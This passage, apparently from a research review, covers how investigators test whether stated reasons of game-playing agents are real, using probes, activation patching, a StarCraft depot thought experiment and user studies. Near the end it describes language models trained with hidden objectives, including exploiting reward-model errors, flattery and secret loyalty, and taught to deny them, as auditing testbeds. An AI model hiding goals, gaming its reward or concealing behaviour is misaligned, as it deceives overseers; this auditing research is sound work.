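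The researchers collected about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and the corner split. Always guessing that the agent would go to the cheese would have been right 71.4% of the time. Predicting from three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the point where the paths split, raised this to 82.4%. The straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the agent's choice even after the researchers accounted for the length of the walk. An agent that weighed the effort of reaching the cheese would not need the straight-line distance, so being near the cheese on the screen seems to trigger the agent's pursuit.

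Halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels are most active at the cheese's position. To test whether the network uses these channels, the researchers replaced the channels' activity with activity from another maze. The agent's preferred move at the split changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different position in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same position. The channels therefore affect the agent mainly, but not only, through the cheese's position.

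Researchers could redirect a maze-solving agent by changing just one of the 32,768 numbers at one stage of its network. Setting a high value in one of the 11 channels that track the cheese often sent the agent towards the matching part of the maze, even past the real cheese. They measured this effect by taking the geometric mean of the probabilities that the agent gave to each move on the way to the chosen square. The result was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the actual cheese worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking it.

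The redirected agent also ignored some of the chosen squares, just as it ignores the cheese in some mazes. This suggests that the edit changed where the network located the cheese but not the agent's preferences. Another experiment also suggests this. The researchers recorded the network's activity with and without cheese in a maze, then subtracted the difference from its activity while the agent was playing. The agent became much less likely to go for the cheese, often acting as if it couldn't see any. Adding the difference instead did not make it more likely to go for the cheese. If the difference measured how much the agent wanted cheese, one would expect adding it to have an effect too.

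### Later moves in chess

In chess, researchers can examine more closely whether an agent makes one move to set up a later one. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network of Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine. The full engine searches possible continuations, but they used only the network, which suggests a move in a single pass, without that search.

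In one chess puzzle, White moves a knight to a square where a pawn must take it, then gives checkmate with a rook on another square. The natural explanation is that White gives up the knight to make way for the mate. But a network could also choose the knight move because it has learned that such sacrifices tend to be good, without representing the rook's move.

The researchers selected 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker network doesn't. They slightly altered each position, for example by removing a piece, in a way that changed Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network. Then they used a technique called activation patching, in which they ran Leela on the original puzzle but replaced its activity at one square in one layer with the activity from the altered version. They measured how much this reduced the log odds of the correct move, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is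 the move's probability.

In the tenth layer, patching the square where the player's next piece would land reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most sensitive of the other 61 squares, which exclude the first move's landing square and the altered square, reduced the log odds by only 0.55.

One component of the chess network Leela often passes information from the square of a later move to the square of the first move. Of its 4,096 connections between pairs of squares, cutting only the one between these two reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Cutting all the others together had a much smaller effect. In positions where Leela finds a single best line of play, a simple probe predicted the player's next move after the opponent's reply with 92% accuracy.

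For these puzzles, "it gave up the knight to play the rook move" is better supported than most explanations of game-playing agents, because disturbing the information about the later move changes the network's choice of the first move. But the puzzles were specially selected. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply lands on the square the player has just moved to, usually to take a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% before selection. The effects were weaker in the rest. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position.

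Later work supports this caution. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and about several lines of play, but that this depends heavily on the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats Jenner and colleagues' tests on "forgotten" puzzles and concludes that the look-ahead works normally there, but learned priors, meaning general preferences from training, override it. In such cases, an explanation based only on the look-ahead would justify a move that the network didn't choose.

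### Concepts taught to grandmasters

Probes can find only what an investigator thinks to look for. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) instead extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They illustrated each concept with typical positions and taught the concepts to four leading grandmasters, who got better at solving such positions.

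The study had only four players, so it can show only that this kind of teaching is possible. The result is still important for explaining an agent's motives, because a strong agent may act for reasons that no human player has a word for. A language model trained on human commentary would probably replace such a reason with a familiar one.

The grandmasters' success is evidence that a concept is useful and that people can learn it. But to explain a particular AlphaZero move by that concept, an investigator would also have to show that changing the network's representation of the concept in that position changes the move.

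### Plans, targets and final goals

These studies support different claims about purpose. The Sokoban network contains a plan, meaning a set of future moves that guides what the agent does now, while the maze network contains the position of a target. Neither is a final goal, which would explain why the agent pursues that plan or target and would stay the same when the situation changes.

A network can track a target that is not the agent's current goal. The maze agent's channels track the cheese even in mazes where it goes to the corner, so an investigator who found "cheese" in the network could not infer from that alone what the agent was about to pursue. Mini and colleagues describe the agent as having several goals that depend on the context. One could also describe it as having a set of reactions to what is on the screen, and that description fits the influence of straight-line distance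 at least as well.

The case for a goal is stronger in Sokoban. The network builds routes backward from the targets and replaces them when obstacles block them, and the agent returns to a good plan after an edit. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the agent is a "mesa-optimizer", a system that has learned to pursue a goal of its own through internal reasoning. They have good evidence that the agent aims to connect boxes to targets, but this doesn't establish that it does so in order to finish the level. When Bush and colleagues showed the network levels with boxes and targets but no player, it still formed routes, although nobody could push anything. The network may simply produce routes whenever it receives an image with boxes and targets.

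For AlphaStar's depots, a plan might be "raise the depots, then bring back the army", a target might be the entrance, and the final goal might be to win. A probe that detected the plan a few seconds in advance would not rule out habit, because an agent that copies human players can also represent the next steps of a familiar routine. The investigator would need to find activity that represents attackers being kept outside, and show that changing only that activity changes whether the agent raises the depots.

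### From puzzles to real-time strategy

The closest work on a game like StarCraft studied OpenAI Five, an agent that plays Dota 2, in which two teams of five heroes fight in real time to destroy each other's base. In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) trained a model to predict the agent's subgoals from its internal activity. They report signs that the agent planned towards subgoals minutes before carrying them out, and examined these predictions during its matches against the world champions.

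Much of a match is predictable from the state of play, which makes decoding a subgoal so early less impressive. If one side is clearly winning near an enemy tower, a good commentator could also predict an attack on the tower. The comparison with a probe on the game input therefore matters even more here than in Sokoban. Only editing the network's internal state could show that the decoded subgoal guides the heroes.

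The size of Dota 2 makes it harder to find an agent's goals and plans inside its network. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a match lasts about 20,000 steps, and the agent receives about 16,000 values at each step. A team also can't see parts of the map that are far from its own units and buildings.

Labelling the training data for a probe is harder when a game hides information. Everything in Sokoban is visible, so an investigator can train a probe on what really happens. In StarCraft, an agent may expect an attack that never comes. If the probe's labels record only real attacks, that expectation would be treated as an error, although it might be the reason for the agent's action. The investigator would need situations in which the agent's expectation is wrong, such as when a feint has misled it.

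Plans are also harder to read when there are many units. The Sokoban plan is readable because the network has a place for every square, and one arrow per square is enough to describe the plan. An army can contain dozens of units that cross the same ground at different times and for different purposes, so one arrow per square would not be enough. Even with four boxes, the Sokoban network needs separate channels for routes it will use later, so that two boxes can pass through the same square in different directions.

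Plans can also depend on timing. In Sokoban, nothing happens until the player moves, so a map of routes doesn't need to include times. But raising depots before the attackers arrive differs from raising them afterward only in timing. A small experiment by Bush and colleagues suggests that timing could make a large difference to what probes find. They trained the same kind of agent on a simple version of Pac-Man, where ghosts chase the player, and found little evidence of the route map that had worked so well in Sokoban. Probes succeeded only when they were limited to predicting which squares the agent would visit in the next 16 steps, and even then it was unclear whether the network also represented the direction of travel.

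Networks that play through language are even larger. In 2026, Yan and colleagues studied a Diplomacy player using internal features from a second language model, so editing those features would not change the player's moves.

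## Testing whether a stated reason is the real one

A reward bar, a language model or a probe can each provide a reason for an agent's action, and any of these reasons can be wrong. Researchers test them in five main ways. The weakest test is to ask people whether an explanation satisfies them. A better test is whether it helps them predict what the agent does next. Researchers can also replace or scramble the policy to see whether the explanation changes, or remove the stated reason to see whether the behaviour changes. The strongest test of an explanation method is whether it can recover a goal that researchers planted in the agent.

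### Two agents that build the same depot

A supply depot raises a StarCraft player's unit limit, the number of units the player can have at once. In an invented example, two agents each build a depot at the same point in a match, with 300 minerals saved and room for two more units. One agent does this to make room for more units, while the other builds a depot whenever it has 300 minerals. In most matches, both agents run short of room just as they reach 300 minerals, so they play alike. An explainer gives the same reason for both: "It built the depot to raise its unit limit."

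Satisfaction ratings can't tell these agents apart, because people would be rating the same sentence about the same action. Both agents would probably get high marks, since the sentence is what a good player would say. Ratings can show whether people find an explanation confusing, but not whether it is true.

Prediction is a more demanding test, because an explanation fails if people who rely on it keep expecting the wrong action. But the explanation "it builds depots when it runs short of room" predicts both agents well in ordinary matches. Suppose the agents act differently at only one moment in 20, when they have 300 minerals and plenty of room. A test with 20 randomly chosen moments then has a $0.95^{20} \approx 36\%$ chance of including no such moment. An investigator could choose such moments deliberately, but only after suspecting that minerals might be the trigger.

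Replacing or scrambling the policy tests the explainer rather than the agent. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned weights of image classifiers with random ones. Some saliency methods still produced almost the same maps, so those maps could not show what the classifiers had learned. In the depot example, the investigator would keep the situation and the action fixed and swap the limit agent for the habit agent. An explainer that receives only the situation and the action, like the one for Frogger, would give the same reason for both agents, and that reason would be wrong for at least one of them.

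If the explanation does change, the explainer is responding to something about the policy, but the new explanation may be wrong too. For example, a decision tree that copies either agent's ordinary play could check minerals or room, since both fit that play, and which one it checks may be a matter of chance.

The investigator removes the stated reason by giving the agent plenty of room for more units, while leaving its minerals at 300. The table shows how often each agent would then build a depot, including a third agent that builds out of habit whenever it has room for only two more units.

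| Minerals | Room for more units | Depots about to finish | Limit agent | Mineral habit | Room habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 2 | 0 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 300 | 40 | 0 | 5% | 95% | 5% |
| 120 | 2 | 0 | 95% | 5% | 95% |
| 300 | 2 | 3 | 5% | 95% | 95% |

When there is room for 40 more units, the limit agent stops building depots and the agent with the mineral habit continues, so this test distinguishes those two. It doesn't distinguish the limit agent from the agent with the room habit. To do that, the investigator has to guarantee the outcome whether or not the agent acts, as in Ward and colleagues' test of intention. If three depots are about to finish, the unit limit will soon rise without another one, and only the limit agent stops building.

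The agent must be able to observe the change. If the investigator secretly altered the game so that depots no longer raised the limit, the limit agent would keep building them because it would still expect them to work. An agent with a more complicated habit, one that also depends on unfinished depots, would match the limit agent in every row of the table. Ruling out such a habit would require testing more situations or examining the network. Roy and colleagues' measure of causal faithfulness and the edits to language models' written reasoning apply the same idea to the stated reason itself.

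Removing a reason tests only one explanation of one agent. To test the method itself, an investigator could use it on networks trained with known goals. For example, the investigator could reward one network for keeping room free and train another to imitate a script that builds a depot at 300 minerals. A colleague who doesn't know which is which would then use the method to identify them. Guessing would have a 1 in 2 chance of identifying one pair correctly, but only a 1 in 1,024 chance of identifying ten pairs correctly.

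Success would be a reason to trust the method with agents whose goals nobody knows, but planted goals may be easier to find than those that arise in ordinary training. Training may also fail to plant the intended goal, as it did with the CoinRun agent. The investigator therefore has to change the minerals and the room separately to confirm that the two networks differ as intended.

### People who misreport their own reasons

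Experiments on people show that a sincerely stated reason may not be the real one. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position as a reason. When asked directly, almost all denied that position had affected their choice.

In later experiments on "choice blindness", Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) asked people which of two photographed faces they found more attractive, then secretly handed them the other photograph. People usually didn't notice. They explained why they had chosen the face they were handed, and some cited features that only that face had, such as earrings.

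Critics have replied that these experiments don't show that people generally lack access to their reasons. Smith and Miller (1978) pointed out that the effect of position is visible only across many people's choices, and each shopper made just one. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that people report what they are attending to during a task much more accurately than why they did something earlier. The swapped photographs show that people can invent a reason for a choice they never made, but they may still have had a reason for their original choice.

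The replies are a good reason to record players' remarks during a game rather than afterwards, but not to accept them without a test. This matters for agents because explainers like the one for Frogger learn from such remarks.

### How people assess StarCraft players

Studies of people who watch StarCraft suggest that they seldom ask about reasons. In *Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents*, Penney, Dodge and colleagues (2017) showed a 16-minute replay to ten pairs of students who knew the game and asked them to make sense of a supposed AI player's decisions. The player was a human professional, but the students generally believed it was an AI. One attributed its behaviour to how it "must have been programmed".

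In *How the Experts Do It*, Dodge, Penney and colleagues (2018) examined professional commentary on ten tournament games between human players. They sorted 1,024 explanations by the question or questions each one answered.

| Question | Students' questions (202) | Commentators' explanations (1,024) |
|---|---|---|
| What is happening or has happened? | 148 | 595 |
| What could happen? | 16 | 376 |
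| What are the rules or good strategies? | 9 | 233 |
| How good was that action? | 8 | 112 |
| Why did the player do that? | 14 | 27 |
| Why didn't the player do something else? | 7 | 6 |

About 10% of the students' questions and 3% of the commentators' explanations were about why a player did or didn't do something. Two pairs of students asked 140 of the 202 questions, so the students' figures mostly reflect those pairs.

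Surprise prompted about half of the students' "why" questions. Two pairs asked none and said that the player was making standard moves. Building a depot when there is little room left is also standard, so the habit agent would probably not prompt a question until it built a depot it clearly didn't need.

The commentators may have had an expert audience that already understood most of the moves, or too little time to explain them. Dodge and colleagues point out that explaining a reason requires connecting events at two different times while the match continues. Commentators often gave a general rule instead, for example that a player facing certain enemy units needs more zerglings, a cheap unit. Such a rule explains why an action is a good idea, but the audience can easily mistake it for the player's motive. The comment "You need a depot at this point" would fit the limit agent and the habit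 agent equally well.

Viewers also miss many of the events they consider important. Penney and colleagues asked the students to write down every decision that was critical to the outcome. Eight of the ten pairs listed decisions to build a new base, which brings in more resources. Only one of these pairs noted all eight new bases that the players built during the match. In nine cases the researchers could identify what had distracted the students, and in eight of those it was units fighting or seeming about to fight.

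The students also stopped noting scouting once the fighting began, although the players kept scouting and at least one student had called it critical. Professional commentators can be distracted too. One pair had the camera on one battle and missed another in which a player lost a base.

A viewer who judges an agent by memorable moments could therefore be wrong about its purpose, even if they reason well about each moment. For the depot agents, the informative moments are uneventful, when an agent has many minerals and plenty of room. A viewer following a battle would probably not notice that one agent builds a depot and the other doesn't.

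### After-action reviews

A fixed list of questions can direct people's attention to such moments. The US Army developed the after-action review in the 1970s to debrief soldiers after training. Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, adapted it for people who have to decide when to rely on an AI agent. At regular intervals in a match, a person answers these questions:

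1. What should happen in the next few rounds?
2. What actually happened?
3. Why did it happen?
4. What changes would improve the agent's decisions?
5. Would you let the agent make these decisions for you?

Before the last two questions, the person sees the agent's own explanation. The agent played a version of Tug of War, the two-lane game built inside StarCraft II. Unlike AlphaStar, it used a learned model of the game to predict the results of its actions, and the explanation showed some of these predictions as a tree of possible futures.

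In the first study, 11 students tried the procedure. Many said it helped them organise their thoughts, and only one found it unhelpful. These comments are evidence of satisfaction, and the study had no comparison group.

Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, ran a controlled experiment with 65 people who had played strategy games but never studied AI. All of them saw the same explanations and looked for faults in the agent's predictions. The explanations contained ten faults, all based on ones the agent really had, but the researchers exaggerated some so that people could notice them. In one, the agent predicted that it would face two new units of a type, although its opponent had only one building for that type and each building produces one unit per round.

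| Average per participant | With the review questions (33 people) | Without them (32 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten faults found | 23.3% | 8.0% |
| Share of reports that were real faults | 17.9% | 11.6% |

The review questions therefore helped considerably. The difference in faults found is very unlikely to be due to chance ($p<0.0001$), while the evidence for more accurate reports is weaker ($p=0.046$). Khanna and colleagues write that people who used the questions were almost six times as likely to find any particular fault, but this figure is an odds ratio. On average, people with the questions found about three times as large a share of the faults as people without them, and they still missed more than three quarters.

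This experiment didn't test whether people can recognise a false reason. The agent chose its actions using the predictions in the tree, so the reasons in the tree were real, though some contained mistakes. But the procedure could also help people spot false reasons, because they write down what they expect before they see what the agent does. Someone who thinks the habit agent builds depots to make room would predict no depot when it has plenty of room, and would then have to explain why it built one.

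### The case for objective measures

Many researchers still rely on people's ratings of explanations. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that ratings measure people's opinions of an explanation but not whether it helps them do anything. They add that ratings can depend on how a question is worded and who answers it. They consider ratings useful for learning what people prefer, but want researchers to also measure what people can do with an explanation.

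For someone looking for faults in an agent, they compare several measures:

| What people have to identify | Advantage | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's next action | Easy to check in any game | People may guess it without understanding the agent |
| The agent's overall goal, from a list | Works across many situations | Researchers must train an agent for every goal |
| The agent's next subgoal | Explains long stretches of play | Researchers disagree about what counts as a subgoal |
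| A change that would alter the action | Easy to check by running the agent | Finding the smallest such change takes a lot of computing |

They also suggest timing the answers, although response times vary for many unrelated reasons. For people who work alongside an agent, they recommend measuring the team's results and how often its members get in each other's way. Good results don't show that the explanation was true or needed, since a team may do well without one.

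For the depot agents, the most useful of these measures is to have people name a change that would alter the action. Someone who believes that the habit agent builds depots to make room would answer that extra room would stop it. The researcher can give the agent extra room, see that it still builds the depot and mark the answer wrong. Removing a stated reason therefore also tests whether people have understood the agent.

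Researchers use the word "objective" in different ways. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls an assessment objective if it uses only the agent's actions and rewards, without human feedback. The survey also reports that there is no consensus on how to measure explainability. A measure can be objective in this sense or another and still fail to test whether the stated reason is the real one. For example, how accurately people predict an agent's next action can be measured objectively, but in ordinary matches they would predict the limit agent and the habit agent about equally well.

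### Recovering goals planted in game agents

*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested whether explanations let people identify goals that the researchers already knew. The researchers trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman. One received a reward for eating dots, and another for eating energy pills and the ghosts that these make edible. The third received a reward for every moment it survived, and the fourth lost points for every moment it stayed alive, so it did best by dying quickly.

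One hundred people each answered 16 questions, four for each kind of explanation. Each question showed a game situation and an explanation and asked which of the four goals the agent had. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. After each set of four questions, people rated from 1 to 5 how well that kind of explanation had helped them understand the goal.

| Explanation | Correct goal | Rated understanding |
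|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment from the agent's training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

The ratings were a poor guide to which explanation worked. People felt they understood the description of the next action almost as well as the video, but they were right far less often with the description. When they were "very confident" in an answer based on the next action, they were right only 20.8% of the time. Confidence was a better sign of accuracy with the video. Accuracy there rose from 31.2% for "unconfident" answers to 60.3% for "very confident" ones.

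The expected rewards helped people mainly with the agent that did best by dying, for which 50.5% of answers were correct. It was the only agent that expected negative rewards, so people could recognise it by the minus sign. For the other three goals, accuracy was close to chance.

People who were shown a description of the agent's next action identified the surviving agent 46.5% of the time. This may partly reflect a general preference for that answer, since they chose survival in 36% of all their answers based on this explanation, whatever the agent's goal was. Towers and colleagues suggest that people prefer to believe that an agent is trying to survive or eat dots rather than die. With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals.

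The video's success is also hard to interpret. The video shows the agent continuing to play from a similar situation, and the study had no group that watched ordinary play. People may have inferred the goal from the extra footage, much as an observer would in inverse planning.

The study also treats the training reward as the agent's goal. The researchers noticed that the agents sometimes played poorly at the goals they were trained on, so some answers scored as wrong may have been reasonable descriptions of what an agent had learned. All four options were goals, so no one could answer that an agent was acting out of habit.

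### Planted goals in language models

Tests with language models have gone further in hiding the answer from the investigator. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model with the hidden objective of exploiting errors in the systems that score language models during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective. The fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not.

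Testing methods on one model can't show which work in general. For *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues therefore produced 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. To confirm the planting had worked, they tested each model in 50 situations designed to bring out its behaviour. All 56 displayed it more strongly than the original model.

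Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as the investigator. It questioned each model, sometimes with an extra tool, and then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Also many automatically written passages for the model to continue | 58.0% |
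| Also changes to the model's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Tools that examine or change a model's internal activity did worse than the best prompting tools, although some helped with certain models. Results also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The tool that gives a model passages to continue succeeded in over 80% of runs when the model had learned its behaviour from documents describing it, but helped much less when the model had learned from example conversations.

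Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could uncover good evidence without improving the investigator's guesses. The investigator sometimes made little use of the tool, and sometimes failed to separate the evidence from noise or to turn it into the right hypothesis. A probe that works well when its designer reads it might therefore be of little help to someone who doesn't know what to look for.

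Most of these results concern behaviour rather than motives. An investigator can discover that a model flatters people without learning whether it does so to please them, to get something from them or out of habit. The teams in Marks and colleagues' exercise had to find the objective behind the model's odd behaviours, which is closer to identifying the purpose of an agent's action.

### Comparable tests for game agents

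Several studies of game agents contain parts of such a test. Huber and colleagues gave their Pacman agents different rewards, and Olson and colleagues deliberately introduced a fault into a Space Invaders agent. Zhang and colleagues' rescue game comes closest to the two depot agents because one of its agents moved in a fixed pattern, but the rescue game's agents followed rules written by hand.

None of these studies asked investigators to find an unknown goal, without a list of possible answers, in a network trained to play a full strategy game. Such a test seems feasible in Tug of War, where researchers have already trained agents and recorded their predictions. They could train some networks to build for a purpose and others to imitate a script with a simple trigger, then change the game in controlled ways to confirm what each network had learned. Investigators would receive the networks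 and replays and report a purpose, a trigger or neither. Allowing "neither" matters because an investigator who expects every agent to have a goal will also find one for an agent that only imitates a script.
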